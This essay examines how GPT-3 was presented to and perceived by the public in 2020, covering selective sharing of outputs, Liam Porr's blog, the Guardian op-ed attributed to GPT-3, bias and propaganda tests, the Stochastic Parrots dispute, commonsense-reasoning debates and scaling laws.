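
Suppose one GPT-3 output in five is striking, and a user generates ten and posts the best. The chance that all ten are dull is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the user has a striking one to post about 89% of the time. A viewer who sees only the posts would conclude that GPT-3 nearly always succeeds, although in this example it fails four times out of five.

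One in five is a realistic figure. Robert Dale, an industry columnist for the journal *Natural Language Engineering*, reported in *GPT-3* that the independent researcher Gwern Branwen needed about five samples of fiction to find one worth showing, compared with about a hundred with GPT-2. Gwern (2020) also tried GPT-3 on Tom Swifties, which are puns on how a speaker says something, and got two good ones out of 22. Max Woolf, a data scientist quoted by Willison (2020), judged 30–40% of his GPT-3 comic tweets usable, against 5–10% with GPT-2. The table applies the same calculation to these rates, taking 35% for Woolf's tweets.

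| Model and task | Share of outputs worth showing | Chance of at least one in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fiction | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-3, puns | 10% | 65% |
| GPT-3, fiction | 20% | 89% |
| GPT-3, comic tweets | 35% | 99% |

The calculation treats the ten tries as independent, which is not quite right, since a poor prompt can spoil all of them. But it helps explain why GPT-3 seemed to arrive so suddenly. When the model became twenty times better at fiction, a user willing to try ten times went from usually having nothing to post to nearly always having something.

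Sharing then filtered the outputs a second time. If a hundred users each posted the best of their ten outputs, a viewer who saw only the most popular post saw one output out of a thousand.

People also tended to share shocking results. Jerome Pesenti, then head of AI at Facebook, posted offensive tweets that GPT-3 had written from single words such as "Jews" and "women". AIhub collected his post with others like it, including one from 6 August in which Abubakar Abid reported how hard it was to get GPT-3 to write text about Muslims that did not involve violence. Pesenti's examples proved only that GPT-3 could produce such text. Abid made a more serious claim about how often it did, which a few screenshots could not establish.

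Few viewers could check the demonstrations themselves. According to Synced, Gary Marcus, a New York University professor and prominent critic of such models, had repeatedly asked for access and not received it. A science writer who covered GPT-3 for the Heidelberg Laureate Forum was also on the waiting list. He found the texts "eerily believable" and warned readers that people had cherry-picked every example, good or bad.

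A few projects let outsiders send text to GPT-3 indirectly. In *Fun with GPT-3* (2020), a developer tried Learn From Anyone, a site where visitors could question an imitation of a famous person, and suspected that a longer hidden prompt would have improved the answers. The answers he got depended on the site's prompt as well as on the model.

Sharing only selected outputs made GPT-3 look more reliable than it was, which should have increased public concern. But people who knew about the discarded outputs had good reason not to worry about the next impressive screenshot.

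### Liam Porr's blog

Liam Porr, a computer science student at the University of California, Berkeley, used GPT-3 to write posts without telling readers. He had no access to the model, so he found a doctoral student who did. Porr wrote a headline and an introduction for each post, and the other student ran them through GPT-3, which returned several completed versions. Porr published one under the pen name Adolos. He chose self-help because GPT-3 was good at pretty language and bad at logic.

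The first post, "Feeling unproductive? Maybe you should stop overthinking", reached the top of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers and start-up founders. Porr kept posting almost daily for about two weeks and ended on 3 August with "What I would do with GPT-3 if I had no ethics" (Porr, 2020, *Nothing but Words*). By then he counted 26,000 visits and 60 subscribers.

He said he had edited as little as possible. He corrected some simple grammar and a Bob Dylan line that GPT-3 had credited to Emerson. These changes were small, but an error like the misattributed lyric can reveal that a machine wrote the text.

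One reader wrote to Porr to ask whether GPT-3 was the author. On Hacker News, three or four commenters out of dozens voiced the same suspicion. One of them said that either GPT-3 or "the human equivalent" had written the post, and another user replied that such a remark wasn't acceptable in the community. Other members downvoted the comments that raised the suspicion.

The 26,000 visits to the blog show only that people clicked on headlines, which Porr had written. Some readers probably noticed the poor writing and left. Some accounts still came close to claiming that GPT-3 had fooled 26,000 people, including the Heidelberg Laureate Forum article, which described Porr as tricking "tens of thousands of readers". TechTalks' *An AI-written blog highlights bad human judgment on GPT-3* (2020) checked the evidence and found that it supported much less. The post had 198 points and 71 comments in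 22 threads, but only one thread approved of its argument. Most commenters were exchanging their own experiences of being unproductive.

Porr also had no human-written post for comparison. A dull human essay under the same headline might have done equally well, so his result doesn't show how much of the success was due to GPT-3. But unlike the participants in Brown and colleagues' quiz, Porr's readers had no warning to look for machine writing. His blog is therefore useful evidence on a narrower point, that a GPT-3 article could pass through a busy forum of technically minded people without most of them flagging it as machine-written.

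TechTalks went further and suspected that a person had written parts of the blog. It pointed to a post whose narrator mentions overcoming one plateau after another "since I've started this blog", even though the model had no information about where Porr would publish its text. This argument is weak because GPT-3 was continuing the introduction to a blog post, and bloggers often write about their blogs. TechTalks had a better reason for asking Porr to publish his settings and prompts, which would let someone with access repeat the experiment. Its writer still conceded that the overthinking post stayed on topic and read like the work of an amateur.

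The story reached the technology press in mid-August, and every headline TechTalks looked at used the phrase "fake blog". Porr's experiment came closest that summer to a public deception with GPT-3, but the readers it fooled lost only the few minutes they spent reading bland productivity advice.

### How big was the audience?

OpenAI's Twitter account gained about 16,000 followers between the paper's release in May and the weekend after the first viral demonstrations, according to Business of Business. About 5,000 of them came in the last five days, or 1,000 a day. The demonstrations roughly quadrupled the rate, which had been about 230 a day in the weeks before. The total was still small compared with AI Dungeon's million players.

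Follower counts understate an audience, since most people who see a tweet do not follow the company it mentions. According to Gwern's Twitter statistics, two GPT-3 tweets from 18 June, one of them about the puns, each appeared on users' screens about 55,000 times, though the number of people may be far smaller because the same person can see a tweet several times. Around 6% of those appearances led to a click, a like or some other response. Gwern was one enthusiast posting a month before the wave, and the July videos must have been seen much more widely.

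Google searches followed the same course. *Doctor GPT-3*, a newsletter from late July, reproduced a Google Trends chart with a barely visible bump followed by a steep rise after Shameem's first video. The author concluded that presentation mattered, since the video showed the same model OpenAI had described in May. But Google Trends shows searches only relative to the highest point on the chart. The spike would look the same for fifty thousand people as for fifty million, so the chart shows when interest rose but not how many people searched.

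### What the general press printed

In late August, MIT Technology Review's *GPT-3, Bloviator* reported that hundreds of media outlets had discussed GPT-3. Dale thought the release got far more coverage than a technical advance in language processing normally would, and called it the most significant AI news event of the year. He listed headlines from four general news organisations, with web addresses that show where each article appeared.

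| Date (2020) | Outlet | Section | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July | BBC News | Technology | "Have we seen our future?" |
| 29 July | The New York Times | Opinion | "How do you know a human wrote this?" |
| 6 August | The Economist | Science and technology | "A new AI language model generates poetry and prose" |
| 26 August | The Telegraph | Technology | "Forget deepfakes – we should be very worried about AI-generated text" |

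The Independent ran a story on 20 July about a "mind-blowing" tool that could design websites and prescribe medicine. In September, The Guardian published an opinion piece attributed to GPT-3.

Someone who read one of these papers every day could have learned about GPT-3, but could easily have missed it by skipping the technology pages. Three of the four articles in the table were in sections for readers already interested in technology or science, and the fourth was an opinion piece. This is only moderate evidence of a narrow readership, because the sections are taken from web addresses, which don't show whether an article was also on the front page.

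Some of the headlines were alarming. The New York Times wrote that machines were getting "terrifyingly good" at writing. Dale found the articles calmer than their headlines and noticed a common pattern in them: awe at what GPT-3 could do, sometimes worry about the future of humanity, and then an acknowledgement that the technology was a long way from posing such a threat.

Within about a week of Shameem's first video, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted, "The GPT-3 hype is way too much." He thanked people for their compliments but said that the model had serious weaknesses and sometimes made very silly mistakes. He wrote that AI was going to change the world, but that GPT-3 was "just a very early glimpse".

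MIT Technology Review quoted Altman's tweet at length, and Mind Matters (2020) noted that the tone of The Independent's story changed when it reached his remark. The quotation was effective because the head of a company has little obvious motive to talk down its product. Reporters made less use of the other half of the message, that much more powerful systems were coming.

### Mainly technologists?

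Observers generally thought the demonstrations spread mainly among people in technology. Delip Rao, a researcher, wrote in *GPT-3 and a Typology of Hype* that GPT-3 had gone viral "at least in Tech Twitter". *Doctor GPT-3* described programmers and venture capitalists filling Twitter with demonstrations and opinions. Lambda's *GPT-3 A Hitchhiker's Guide* reprinted a tweet by the investor Paul Graham: "Hackers are fascinated by GPT-3. To everyone else it seems a toy."

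These witnesses all worked in technology and followed other people who did, so their feeds would have looked like Tech Twitter whatever was happening elsewhere. Graham's remark is more useful than the others because it refers to outsiders. If he was right, some outsiders had seen GPT-3 and were unimpressed, which would mean it had reached them without alarming them.

The demonstrations also reached writers and academics within weeks. On 15 July, members of MetaFilter, a general-interest forum, were discussing GPT-3 under the title *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a joke about creative writing degrees. One wondered whether students would use it to produce essays good enough for a B-minus. In *Philosophers On GPT-3*, an online collection of short essays, a contributor wrote that he found it disconcerting that the model had produced a plausible interview with him. These people spent a lot of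 time online and had a professional interest in text, so their discussions are poor evidence about anyone else.

The best numerical comparison comes from *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues, 2023), which covers English-language tweets up to 26 March 2023. After bots and irrelevant posts were removed, the dataset contained about 237,000 tweets naming GPT-3, going back to June 2020, and about 1.75 million naming ChatGPT, going back to its release at the end of November 2022. That is about 230 a day for GPT-3 and 15,000 a day for ChatGPT. The GPT-3 average hides the peak of July 2020, but it also includes the months after ChatGPT appeared, when many people had a new reason to mention the older model.

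Miyazaki and colleagues looked at the occupations people gave in their Twitter profiles and found that lawyers and teachers, as well as programmers, were unusually active in discussions of generative AI. But their overall result combines tweets about many tools over several years, and more than half of the tweets named ChatGPT, so it cannot show that lawyers and teachers were talking about GPT-3 in July 2020.

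The people who made, shared and argued about the demonstrations were therefore probably mainly technologists. This is less certain for people who only read about GPT-3 in a newspaper, a group that could have been much larger and left almost no trace. When The New York Times returned to the subject later in the year, *Meet GPT-3. It Has Learned to Code (and Blog and Argue)* (2020) introduced GPT-3 as a new system that a San Francisco laboratory had unveiled over the summer, which suggests that the newspaper's editors did not expect readers to remember the name.

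## The Guardian opinion piece attributed to GPT-3

On 8 September 2020, The Guardian ran an opinion piece headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" and named GPT-3 as the author. The July demonstrations had circulated mostly among technologists, but this piece appeared in a general newspaper and discussed human extinction. It was probably the 2020 publication most likely to make the public worry about GPT-3.

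### From the prompt to the published text

Amana Fontanella-Khan, opinion editor of Guardian US, had the idea for the piece after reading a bedtime story written by an AI. Tobitt (2020) reports in *Guardian opinion editor was ‘blown away’ by AI-written comment piece* that she worked with Liam Porr, the Berkeley student behind the Adolos blog, who ran the prompt through GPT-3.

Part of that prompt was a 49-word opening for the model to continue. The speaker introduces itself as artificial intelligence, says many people think it is a threat to humanity, and cites Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could "spell the end of the human race". It promises to convince the reader not to worry and ends with "Artificial Intelligence will not destroy humans. Believe me." The rest of the prompt was an instruction to write about 500 words, in simple, concise language, on "why humans have nothing to fear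 from AI".

The editors' note under the article, as Fox News quoted it, stopped there. *How persuasive is AI-generated argumentation?*, Hinton and Wagemans's study of the essay's reasoning, reprints the full prompt, which has two more sentences. One was a claim that AI would make people's lives easier and safer, and the other gave the example that driverless cars would make roads safer because computers make fewer errors than people. So the prompt gave GPT-3 the speaker's identity, the subject, the conclusion and a sample argument.

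Porr ran the prompt eight times because the quality of the output varied. Fontanella-Khan then combined the parts she found most thought-provoking. The editors cut lines and paragraphs and changed the order of some of them. The result was a little over 1,100 words, more than twice the length specified in the prompt.

It is unclear how much of GPT-3's output the editors discarded. TechTalks' *The Guardian’s GPT-3-written article misleads readers about AI. Here’s why* (2020) assumed eight essays of 500 words, or 4,000 in all, which would mean they discarded less than three-quarters. Albert Fox Cahn, the director of a New York privacy group, put the share at nearly 90% in *A human wrote this article. You shouldn’t be scared of GPT-3*, a reply The Guardian published that week. Cahn's figure implies essays of almost 1,400 words each. That is possible, since Hinton and Wagemans report that GPT-3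 did not keep to the word limit, but it is close to the most that would fit in the model's 2,048 tokens after the prompt. The true share is probably somewhere between the two estimates.

The Guardian's editors published a step-by-step guide to their editing on 11 September and printed one of the eight outputs in full. According to Hinton and Wagemans, the editors admitted in the guide to problems left out of the original note, including random lists that GPT-3 had reproduced from the internet. The newspaper had said in that note that it "could have just run one of the essays in its entirety", but Hinton and Wagemans thought the complete output clearly could not have run as a normal opinion piece. The other seven may have been better, but the editors chose which one to print and had little reason to pick the worst.

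### Sentences that people wrote

The published essay reproduces some of the human-written opening almost word for word, including Hawking's warning and the promise that AI will not destroy humans. Either the editors carried these lines over or GPT-3 repeated them from its prompt.

Hardly anyone noticed that these lines came from the prompt. Fox News printed them twice in one report, first as part of the introduction that people had fed to the model and then, a few paragraphs later, as something "GPT-3 wrote". Junkee's *‘The Guardian’ Published An Op-Ed By An AI* presented them as GPT-3 stating its argument. It also reproduced a tweet that quoted the passage as proof that "This robot CLEARLY wants to kill us all", although everything in the quoted passage except its first sentence came from the prompt.

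Other memorable lines do seem to have been GPT-3's own, including those saying that its brain was "boiling with ideas" and that humans had enough "blood and gore" to satisfy its curiosity. Fontanella-Khan enjoyed how the tone varied between outputs, which could be cheeky, earnest or like "someone who's ranting in a Yelp review". She said she had wanted to include as many of these voices as possible, which helps explain why the piece jumps about.

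The editors had more influence on the order of the essay. In Mind Matters' *Did GPT-3 Really Write That Guardian Essay Without Human Help?* (2020), Eric Holloway tried to find where they had joined GPT-3's outputs. He compared the letter frequencies of neighbouring stretches of text using cross-entropy, the average penalty for predicting one stretch from the frequencies of another. He found two large jumps, which split the essay into a beginning, a middle and an end, and concluded that the editors had supplied the overall narrative. This is weak evidence, because a change of subject also changes which letters appear, and a text assembled from eight outputs probably has more than two joins. Holloway's employer, moreover, exists partly to promote the idea that humans are exceptional. But the editors had said they rearranged paragraphs, so he was probably right that GPT-3 deserved little credit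 for the essay's structure.

### Was it like editing a human writer?

Critics objected within hours. The Next Web's *The Guardian's GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) complained that the newspaper had published neither its edits nor the original outputs, so readers could not tell whether GPT-3 or the editors deserved the credit. It quoted the science writer Martin Robbins, who compared the method to pasting together lines from spam emails and claiming the spammers had composed Hamlet. Charlie Beckett, who runs a project on journalism and AI at the London School of Economics, told Tobitt it was odd to mention the human role only at the end. He also disliked the "tired cliché of 'scary robots'", since GPT-3 was software. A later Princeton University checklist of pitfalls in AI reporting warns against robot imagery for software and language that implies AI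 has a will of its own.

The editors' main defence was that editing GPT-3 had been "no different to editing a human op-ed". Fontanella-Khan told Tobitt that running a single output would have lost the variety, while running all eight would have been too much. She said a newspaper normally publishes the best and most interesting arguments from what a writer sends, and she had done the same here. In an explainer from RMIT University, a writer who had used GPT-2 to write lyrics for a song contest found the editors' description about right.

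The physical work of editing the GPT-3 piece was probably similar to editing a human writer's opinion piece. Opinion editors do commission pieces on a set subject, cut them heavily, move paragraphs and write the headline. The comparison is much less convincing in other respects. TechTalks pointed out that no publication had ever asked its writer for eight versions of an article to pick the best parts. An opinion writer also normally holds the opinion in the piece. Cahn argued that an author is someone who chooses the argument, the perspective and the goal, and people had chosen all of these before GPT-3 started.

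The editors also left in mistakes that they would presumably have questioned in a human's article. GPT-3 wrote that the word "robot" comes from Greek, although it comes from Czech. It also quoted an unnamed "American reader" who finds its writing entertaining and complained that newspapers had killed its earlier op-eds, but both the reader and the op-eds were made up. An editor who found an invented quotation in a human's article would remove it and might never hire the writer again. Leaving these mistakes in was reasonable if the aim was to show what GPT-3 produces, but then the editors were not treating it as an ordinary contributor.

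That difference in aim is the main weakness of the defence. Readers lose nothing when an editor improves an ordinary op-ed, because they read it for its argument, but they read this one to find out what a machine could do, and every improvement changed the answer. Fontanella-Khan called the piece "representative of what the best outputs of GPT-3 can be". That may be fair, but a reader of the headline would have taken it as typical of GPT-3's essays. As with the July screenshots, the public did not see the failures.

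Even the best parts were not very well argued. Hinton and Wagemans found a discernible argument in nine of the 17 paragraphs, examined five distinct ones in detail, and judged only one acceptable. One of the others was circular, claiming that humans need not worry about AI because they have nothing to fear. Another called for robot rights because "Robots are just like us", which left unclear whether the speaker was a robot or a human. The acceptable argument was that GPT-3 is a servant of humans because it does only what they program it to do. Hinton and Wagemans noted that this is not very reassuring, since humans have good reason to fear other humans.

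Apart from its headline, the Guardian's September 2020 piece was fairly open about how it was made, though the disclosure came late. Its note gave most of the prompt, the number of outputs and a rough account of the editing. Many newspapers now disclose much less. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used detection software to identify 17,059 articles containing AI-written text, classed about 43% of them as a mixture of human and machine writing, and found disclosure "strikingly rare".

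### Why the essay is no evidence of a motive

The most alarming passage in the essay contradicts the instructions GPT-3 was given. GPT-3 wrote that it would "not be able to avoid destroying humankind", because humans make mistakes and would program it to pursue misguided goals. Elsewhere it wrote that eradicating humanity was "a rather useless endeavor" and that it would sacrifice itself for humankind. A reader who believed GPT-3 had real intentions might suspect that it had revealed them by accident in the first passage and was hiding them in the rest.

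A much simpler explanation is that GPT-3, as a base model, was continuing a document in which an AI denies wanting to destroy humans. Plausible continuations are full of robots, extinction and promises of good behaviour because people have written a great deal about those subjects. Porr told Tobitt that GPT-3 had no opinion of its own. If the opening had promised to convince readers that AI would destroy them, the model would very probably have produced an argument for that.

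Diggit Magazine's *How an 'essay writing robot' is echoing the voice of its creators* attributes the contradiction to the training text, in which different people argue for different views about AI. The editing may also have contributed. GPT-3 carried nothing over from one run to the next, so if the two passages came from different outputs, the contradiction arose only when the editors put them in one article.

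Philosophers still disagree about whether such programs are agents at all. *AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship* describes a sceptical view, that they produce text that looks like assertion or intention without the mental states behind it, and a more generous view, that AI can have a kind of agency without intelligence. Whichever view is right, the Guardian essay is very poor evidence of any goals GPT-3 may have had, because other people chose its subject and conclusion. For the same reason, its promises not to harm anyone were no reason for reassurance.

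The passage about misguided goals resembles a serious argument for worrying about AI, that a powerful system could do great damage by pursuing goals people had specified badly. That argument does not depend on who makes it. But in an essay meant to reassure readers, it looked more like a joke at the robot's expense.

### Shares, comments and the limits of both

Tobitt reported on 11 September that people had shared the article more than 46,000 times and that it had reached the Guardian website's ten most-read pieces. TechTalks put the count at over 58,000 by 14 September. Shares fell from roughly 15,000 a day in the first three days to roughly 4,000 a day in the next three, so interest was already fading, although the second period included a weekend. The article also drew more than 1,000 comments.

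These are large numbers for an opinion piece about a language model, but they don't measure how many people read it. TechTalks guessed from the share count alone that it had hundreds of thousands of views, but one person can share an article several times, and many people share articles they haven't read. It is also impossible to know how many readers reached the note at the bottom, or how many had never heard of GPT-3 before. No survey asked readers about AI before and after they read the piece, so any claim that it raised or lowered public concern is a guess.

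The story spread beyond the technology press. Fox News covered it, and according to Queen's University, one of its philosophers, Catherine Stinson, discussed it on *Ontario Morning*, a regional Canadian radio programme. The story also reached the most-read list during a pandemic, which suggests that there was still some room in the news for a striking story about AI.

The essay arguably brought the danger of AI to a general audience. It repeated Hawking's warning to people who might never have read technology news, and some of them said they were frightened. TechTalks described "panic posts" on social media, and Junkee reported that many people found the essay chilling. Cahn wrote that the headline had disconcerted many readers.

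But people who explained what bothered them usually named something other than extinction. Cahn was alarmed as someone who writes op-eds for a living. Laura Smith, deputy editor of California magazine, answered the headline's question with "Absolutely", meaning that a machine might make her obsolete. She quoted a commenter who joked that the Guardian's lifestyle columnists must be nervous. Bailey's *A Robot Didn’t Write This Article* called the piece the latest example of "the viral bot-written article", then discussed what automation would do to creative work. The essay itself barely covered these concerns because the prompt had steered it towards killer robots.

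Much of the discussion was about honesty. According to Hinton and Wagemans, many comments under the article concerned its misleading headline. In *AI-written Guardian Op-Ed*, a thread on the general-interest forum Straight Dope, people argued about how much the editors had contributed, whether a student could get a passing grade this way, and whether the whole thing was hype ahead of a share offering. Nobody in the thread seems to have worried about AI wiping out humanity, and one poster had a song by the comedy duo Flight of the Conchords stuck in their head while reading.

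Other news organisations had repeated the headline's claim. Axios' *Artificial journalism gets a trial run* (2020) described an op-ed "written entirely by artificial intelligence" and treated it as a development in the news business. Fox News used nearly the same phrase. On 1 October, the fact-checker Veena S (2020) ruled in *False* that a robot had not written the entire article. More than two years after publication, and weeks before ChatGPT's release, a linguist was still pointing out on an academic mailing list that the text was the product of the Guardian's editing (Gloning (2022), in *A Robot Wrote This Entire Article*).

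The evidence therefore better supports the second reading, that the piece made AI danger a novelty and moved the argument to journalism. But most of it comes from people who write for a living or enjoy arguing online, who are the most likely to care about authorship. It would not include readers who were frightened by the piece but never wrote about it.

Readers also had no good way to settle the argument about what GPT-3 could do by itself. One member of the Straight Dope forum said it would have been fun to have the model reply to another member's post, but believed it was not available to download. On Porr's advice, Smith tried AI Dungeon. She was impressed when it inferred that a woman crying on a bench had lost her sister. Then it avoided her questions, wrote what she considered pedestrian prose, and had a man in a full body cast turn around to see who was behind him. The essay had scared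 her more than the game did. That is weak evidence against the idea that people only needed to try GPT-3 to become alarmed, because AI Dungeon used a modified GPT-3 and she judged it as a professional writer looking for help with a short story.

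## What specialists feared, and why it did not become a public warning

The Guardian essay brought the idea of human extinction to general readers, though mostly as a joke. Specialists who studied GPT-3 had more considered views but disagreed with one another. Some feared that people would use the model for propaganda, or that it would repeat the prejudices in its training text. Others thought it understood nothing and that people were far too impressed by it. A much smaller group worried less about GPT-3 than about the systems that would follow if larger models kept getting better.

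### Propaganda and prejudice

Brown and colleagues at OpenAI were fairly calm about misuse. They monitored forums where people discuss disinformation, malware and fraud, and found a good deal of talk about misusing language models after GPT-2 came out in 2019, but fewer experiments since then and no successful use. Threat analysts they consulted had seen no change in the operations of state-backed groups. One obstacle was unreliable output. If an automated account writes nonsense once in a hundred posts, a person still has to check them all, which limits how many accounts that person can run. The researchers suspected that later models would be consistent enough to interest such groups more.

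Their tests for prejudice gave more definite results. They fed the model openings such as "The detective was a" and compared the probabilities of male and female words coming next. For 83% of the 388 occupations tested, a male word was more likely. The average logarithm of the female-to-male ratio was −1.11, which, if the logarithms are natural, makes a female word about a third as likely as a male one. When the opening described the person as competent, the average fell to −2.14, or roughly one-eighth as likely. Describing the person as incompetent left the average close to −1.11. Words such as "violent" and "terrorist" also appeared more often with Islam than with other religions, which fits Abubakar Abid's complaint that August about the model's text on Muslims.

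That September, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), two terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, tested how well GPT-3 could write extremist text. *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* compared it with GPT-2, which their centre had studied the year before. GPT-2 had needed 10 to 12 hours of further training on extremist manifestos, and everything it wrote afterwards sounded like a manifesto. GPT-3 needed only a few examples in the prompt. Asked about the QAnon conspiracy theory, it gave neutral and mostly accurate answers, but after three slanted question-and-answer pairs it answered as a believer would. The researchers took their examples from the first or second attempt at each prompt rather than selecting rare successes from many attempts.

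The experiments showed what GPT-3 could write, but they did not show that anyone would join a violent movement after reading it. McGuffie and Newhouse also considered OpenAI's safeguards strong. They saw the larger danger in copycat models without such safeguards, and in September 2020 nobody had yet released a copy of GPT-3.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tested GPT-3's effect on readers in *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, published in May 2021. The study covers six tasks in a disinformation campaign. GPT-3 excelled at producing many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial, with little human help. It did reasonably well at rewriting news articles with a different slant, though that test was small. The study also surveyed readers, using five short, human-selected messages that GPT-3 had written about sanctions on China. After reading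 them, twice as large a share of respondents opposed the sanctions.

That is a striking result for five short messages, although a share can double and still be a minority, and an opinion given just after reading an argument may not last. CSET concluded that GPT-3 would help human propagandists work on a much larger scale without replacing all of them. It called its results a low-end estimate because a real adversary would have fewer scruples and more money.

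### The row over "Stochastic Parrots"

The expert warning that received the most attention in 2020 came out of an employment dispute. On 2 December, Timnit Gebru, co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, tweeted that the company had fired her after a disagreement over a research paper about large language models. Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021) reported that search traffic for "large language models" went from zero to 100 the following week. These figures appear to use Google Trends' relative scale, which shows a sudden jump but not how many people searched.

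Gebru had written the paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others. They asked whether language models could be too big. A stochastic parrot is a system that strings words together by probability without knowing what they mean. The harms the researchers described, as summarised by UW News, the university's news service, were perpetuating racism and causing significant environmental damage. They recommended weighing the environmental and financial costs before building a model, choosing and documenting its training text carefully instead of taking in everything on the web, and pursuing research that did not depend on ever larger models.

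The story had a famous company, a named expert and a conflict, which GPT-3 had mostly lacked. But the conflict was about how Google treated a critic. One headline on *Stochastic Parrots*, a page where Bender collects press coverage, begins "We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google." The paper discussed GPT-3 as only one of several models, including Google's own. Readers who followed the affair closely would have learned that such models were biased, wasteful and controlled by companies that disliked criticism. They would have had little reason to think the models might become dangerously capable, since the paper compared them to parrots, an unthreatening image.

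### Grape juice, bathing suits and what GPT-3 understood

In July 2020, a headline in MIT Technology Review had already called GPT-3 "shockingly good" and "completely mindless". Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made the full case that it was mindless in the same magazine on 22 August. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts.

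Marcus and Davis argued in MIT Technology Review that GPT-3 had learned how words follow one another and nothing about the world. In their best-known example, someone with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, sniffs it, smells nothing and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." They thought it wrote this because sentences about failing to smell something and then drinking it often precede a death. In another example, a lawyer with stained trousers owns a clean and stylish bathing suit, and GPT-3 had him wear it to court.

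The article printed six examples, all failures. The full list, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, contains 157 tests, of which Marcus and Davis counted 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. They had designed the questions to be hard. They had also tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text adventure that ran partly on GPT-3, and dropped every question it answered reasonably, without recording how many. They called the totals "essentially meaningless" as a measure of the model's ability.

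Most of the prompts were run at two settings, one that always chose the likeliest continuation and one that allowed some randomness. For at least two of the six failures the magazine printed, GPT-3 had succeeded at the other setting. When a prompt described a dining table too wide for a doorway, GPT-3 suggested at one setting taking the table apart and at the other cutting the door in half with a table saw, and the magazine printed the second answer. This selection favored failures, the reverse of the problem with the July demonstrations, although Marcus and Davis, unlike most people posting on Twitter, published the result of every test they had run on GPT-3 itself. The selection also matters less for their main practical claim, that nobody could trust what GPT-3 wrote, because a few absurd answers to ordinary questions are enough to establish it.

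Gwern argued that a good output on a test of this kind proves that the model has some piece of knowledge, but a bad output doesn't prove that it lacks that knowledge, because the prompt may be at fault. One of Gwern's examples was the task of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 had scored no better than chance on this task in OpenAI's paper, but a better prompt raised the score above 70%.

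Marcus and Davis had expected this reply. They showed that GPT-3 got the grape juice right when a longer prompt asked whether the mixture was dangerous or safe, but objected that a user cannot know in advance which wording will work. Random guessing would also get that question right half the time, so Gwern's standard, that one successful prompt is enough, is too generous if the prompt narrows the choice that much. The disagreement was partly about whether to ask how often GPT-3 failed or what it could do at its best. People planning to rely on GPT-3 needed to know its failure rate, while its best performance mattered more to those wondering what the next model might do.

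The optimists had some early evidence. Marcus had published a set of easy questions that GPT-2 got wrong, and a user of LessWrong, a forum with many members who worry about advanced AI, gave them to GPT-3 and described the results in a 2020 post, *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*. In the prompt, the user told the model that it was the physicist Stephen Hawking and would answer correctly even when the questions were silly. GPT-3 handled them all well, and the user concluded that it had some common sense, though less than an adult human.

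The argument continued for years as OpenAI updated the model. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, reported that a question that had once produced different nonsense each time now got the same sensible answer every time, which raised the suspicion that somebody had patched the known failures. Another possible reason is instruction tuning, which OpenAI had by then applied to its models. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander retried six of the failures printed in 2020 and got four right answers, one doubtful and one wrong.

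Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, pointed out that retesting only failures can reveal improvement but never decline. They reran 80 of their examples and found that the success rate had risen only from 45% to 50%, a difference that could easily be chance in samples this small. GPT-3 also failed an arithmetic question about frogs on a log that it had answered correctly in 2020. However, their marking was strict, and they failed one answer about eating soup without a spoon only because it mentioned a fork as a possible substitute. They agreed that bizarre answers had become much rarer.

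Marcus then offered to bet that he and Davis could find plenty of failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access. Alexander declined in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he expected them to succeed. His own claim was that each new model would fix most of the mistakes people had found in the last one, and GPT-4 did. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a 2023 forum post, reports that GPT-4 answered all 15 of the old problems its author tried. Readers objected that the problems were probably in its training text by then, though one who reworded a couple of them found that GPT-4 did just as well.

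The claim that systems trained on text could only cut and paste now looks mistaken, because memorisation cannot explain much of what models have done since, including solving open problems in mathematics. The practical warning that a fluent answer may be wrong was correct about GPT-3 and useful to anyone thinking of buying it.

In 2020, though, the sceptical reading mainly gave people a reason to relax. In the Wired story *Did a Person Write This Headline?*, Simonite (2020) recalled Eliza, a simple 1960s chatbot that some users had believed to be intelligent. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told him that people were "still susceptible" to the same mistake. He added that even GPT-3's creators were cautioning against expecting too much of it, and he quoted Sam Altman's tweet about the hype.

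### From a smooth curve to much stronger systems

The most alarming argument about GPT-3 concerned its successors. Gwern set it out in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay begun soon after the GPT-3 paper appeared. The hypothesis is that intelligence comes mostly from applying simple learning methods on a very large scale, so people could build far more capable systems mainly by spending more on computing.

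The argument starts from a measurement. OpenAI had trained models of many sizes and recorded the average penalty each one received for its predictions of the next token. The results fell close to a simple curve:

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

L is the average penalty and C is the amount of computing used in training, measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second. GPT-3 used about 3,640 of these units, which gives a penalty of 1.73. A model would get the same penalty if it always gave the correct token a probability of about 18%. With a thousand times as much computing, the formula gives 1.24, which corresponds to about 29%. Each tenfold increase in computing cuts the penalty by roughly a tenth. The gains continued up to GPT-3's size, although many people had expected them to level off sooner.

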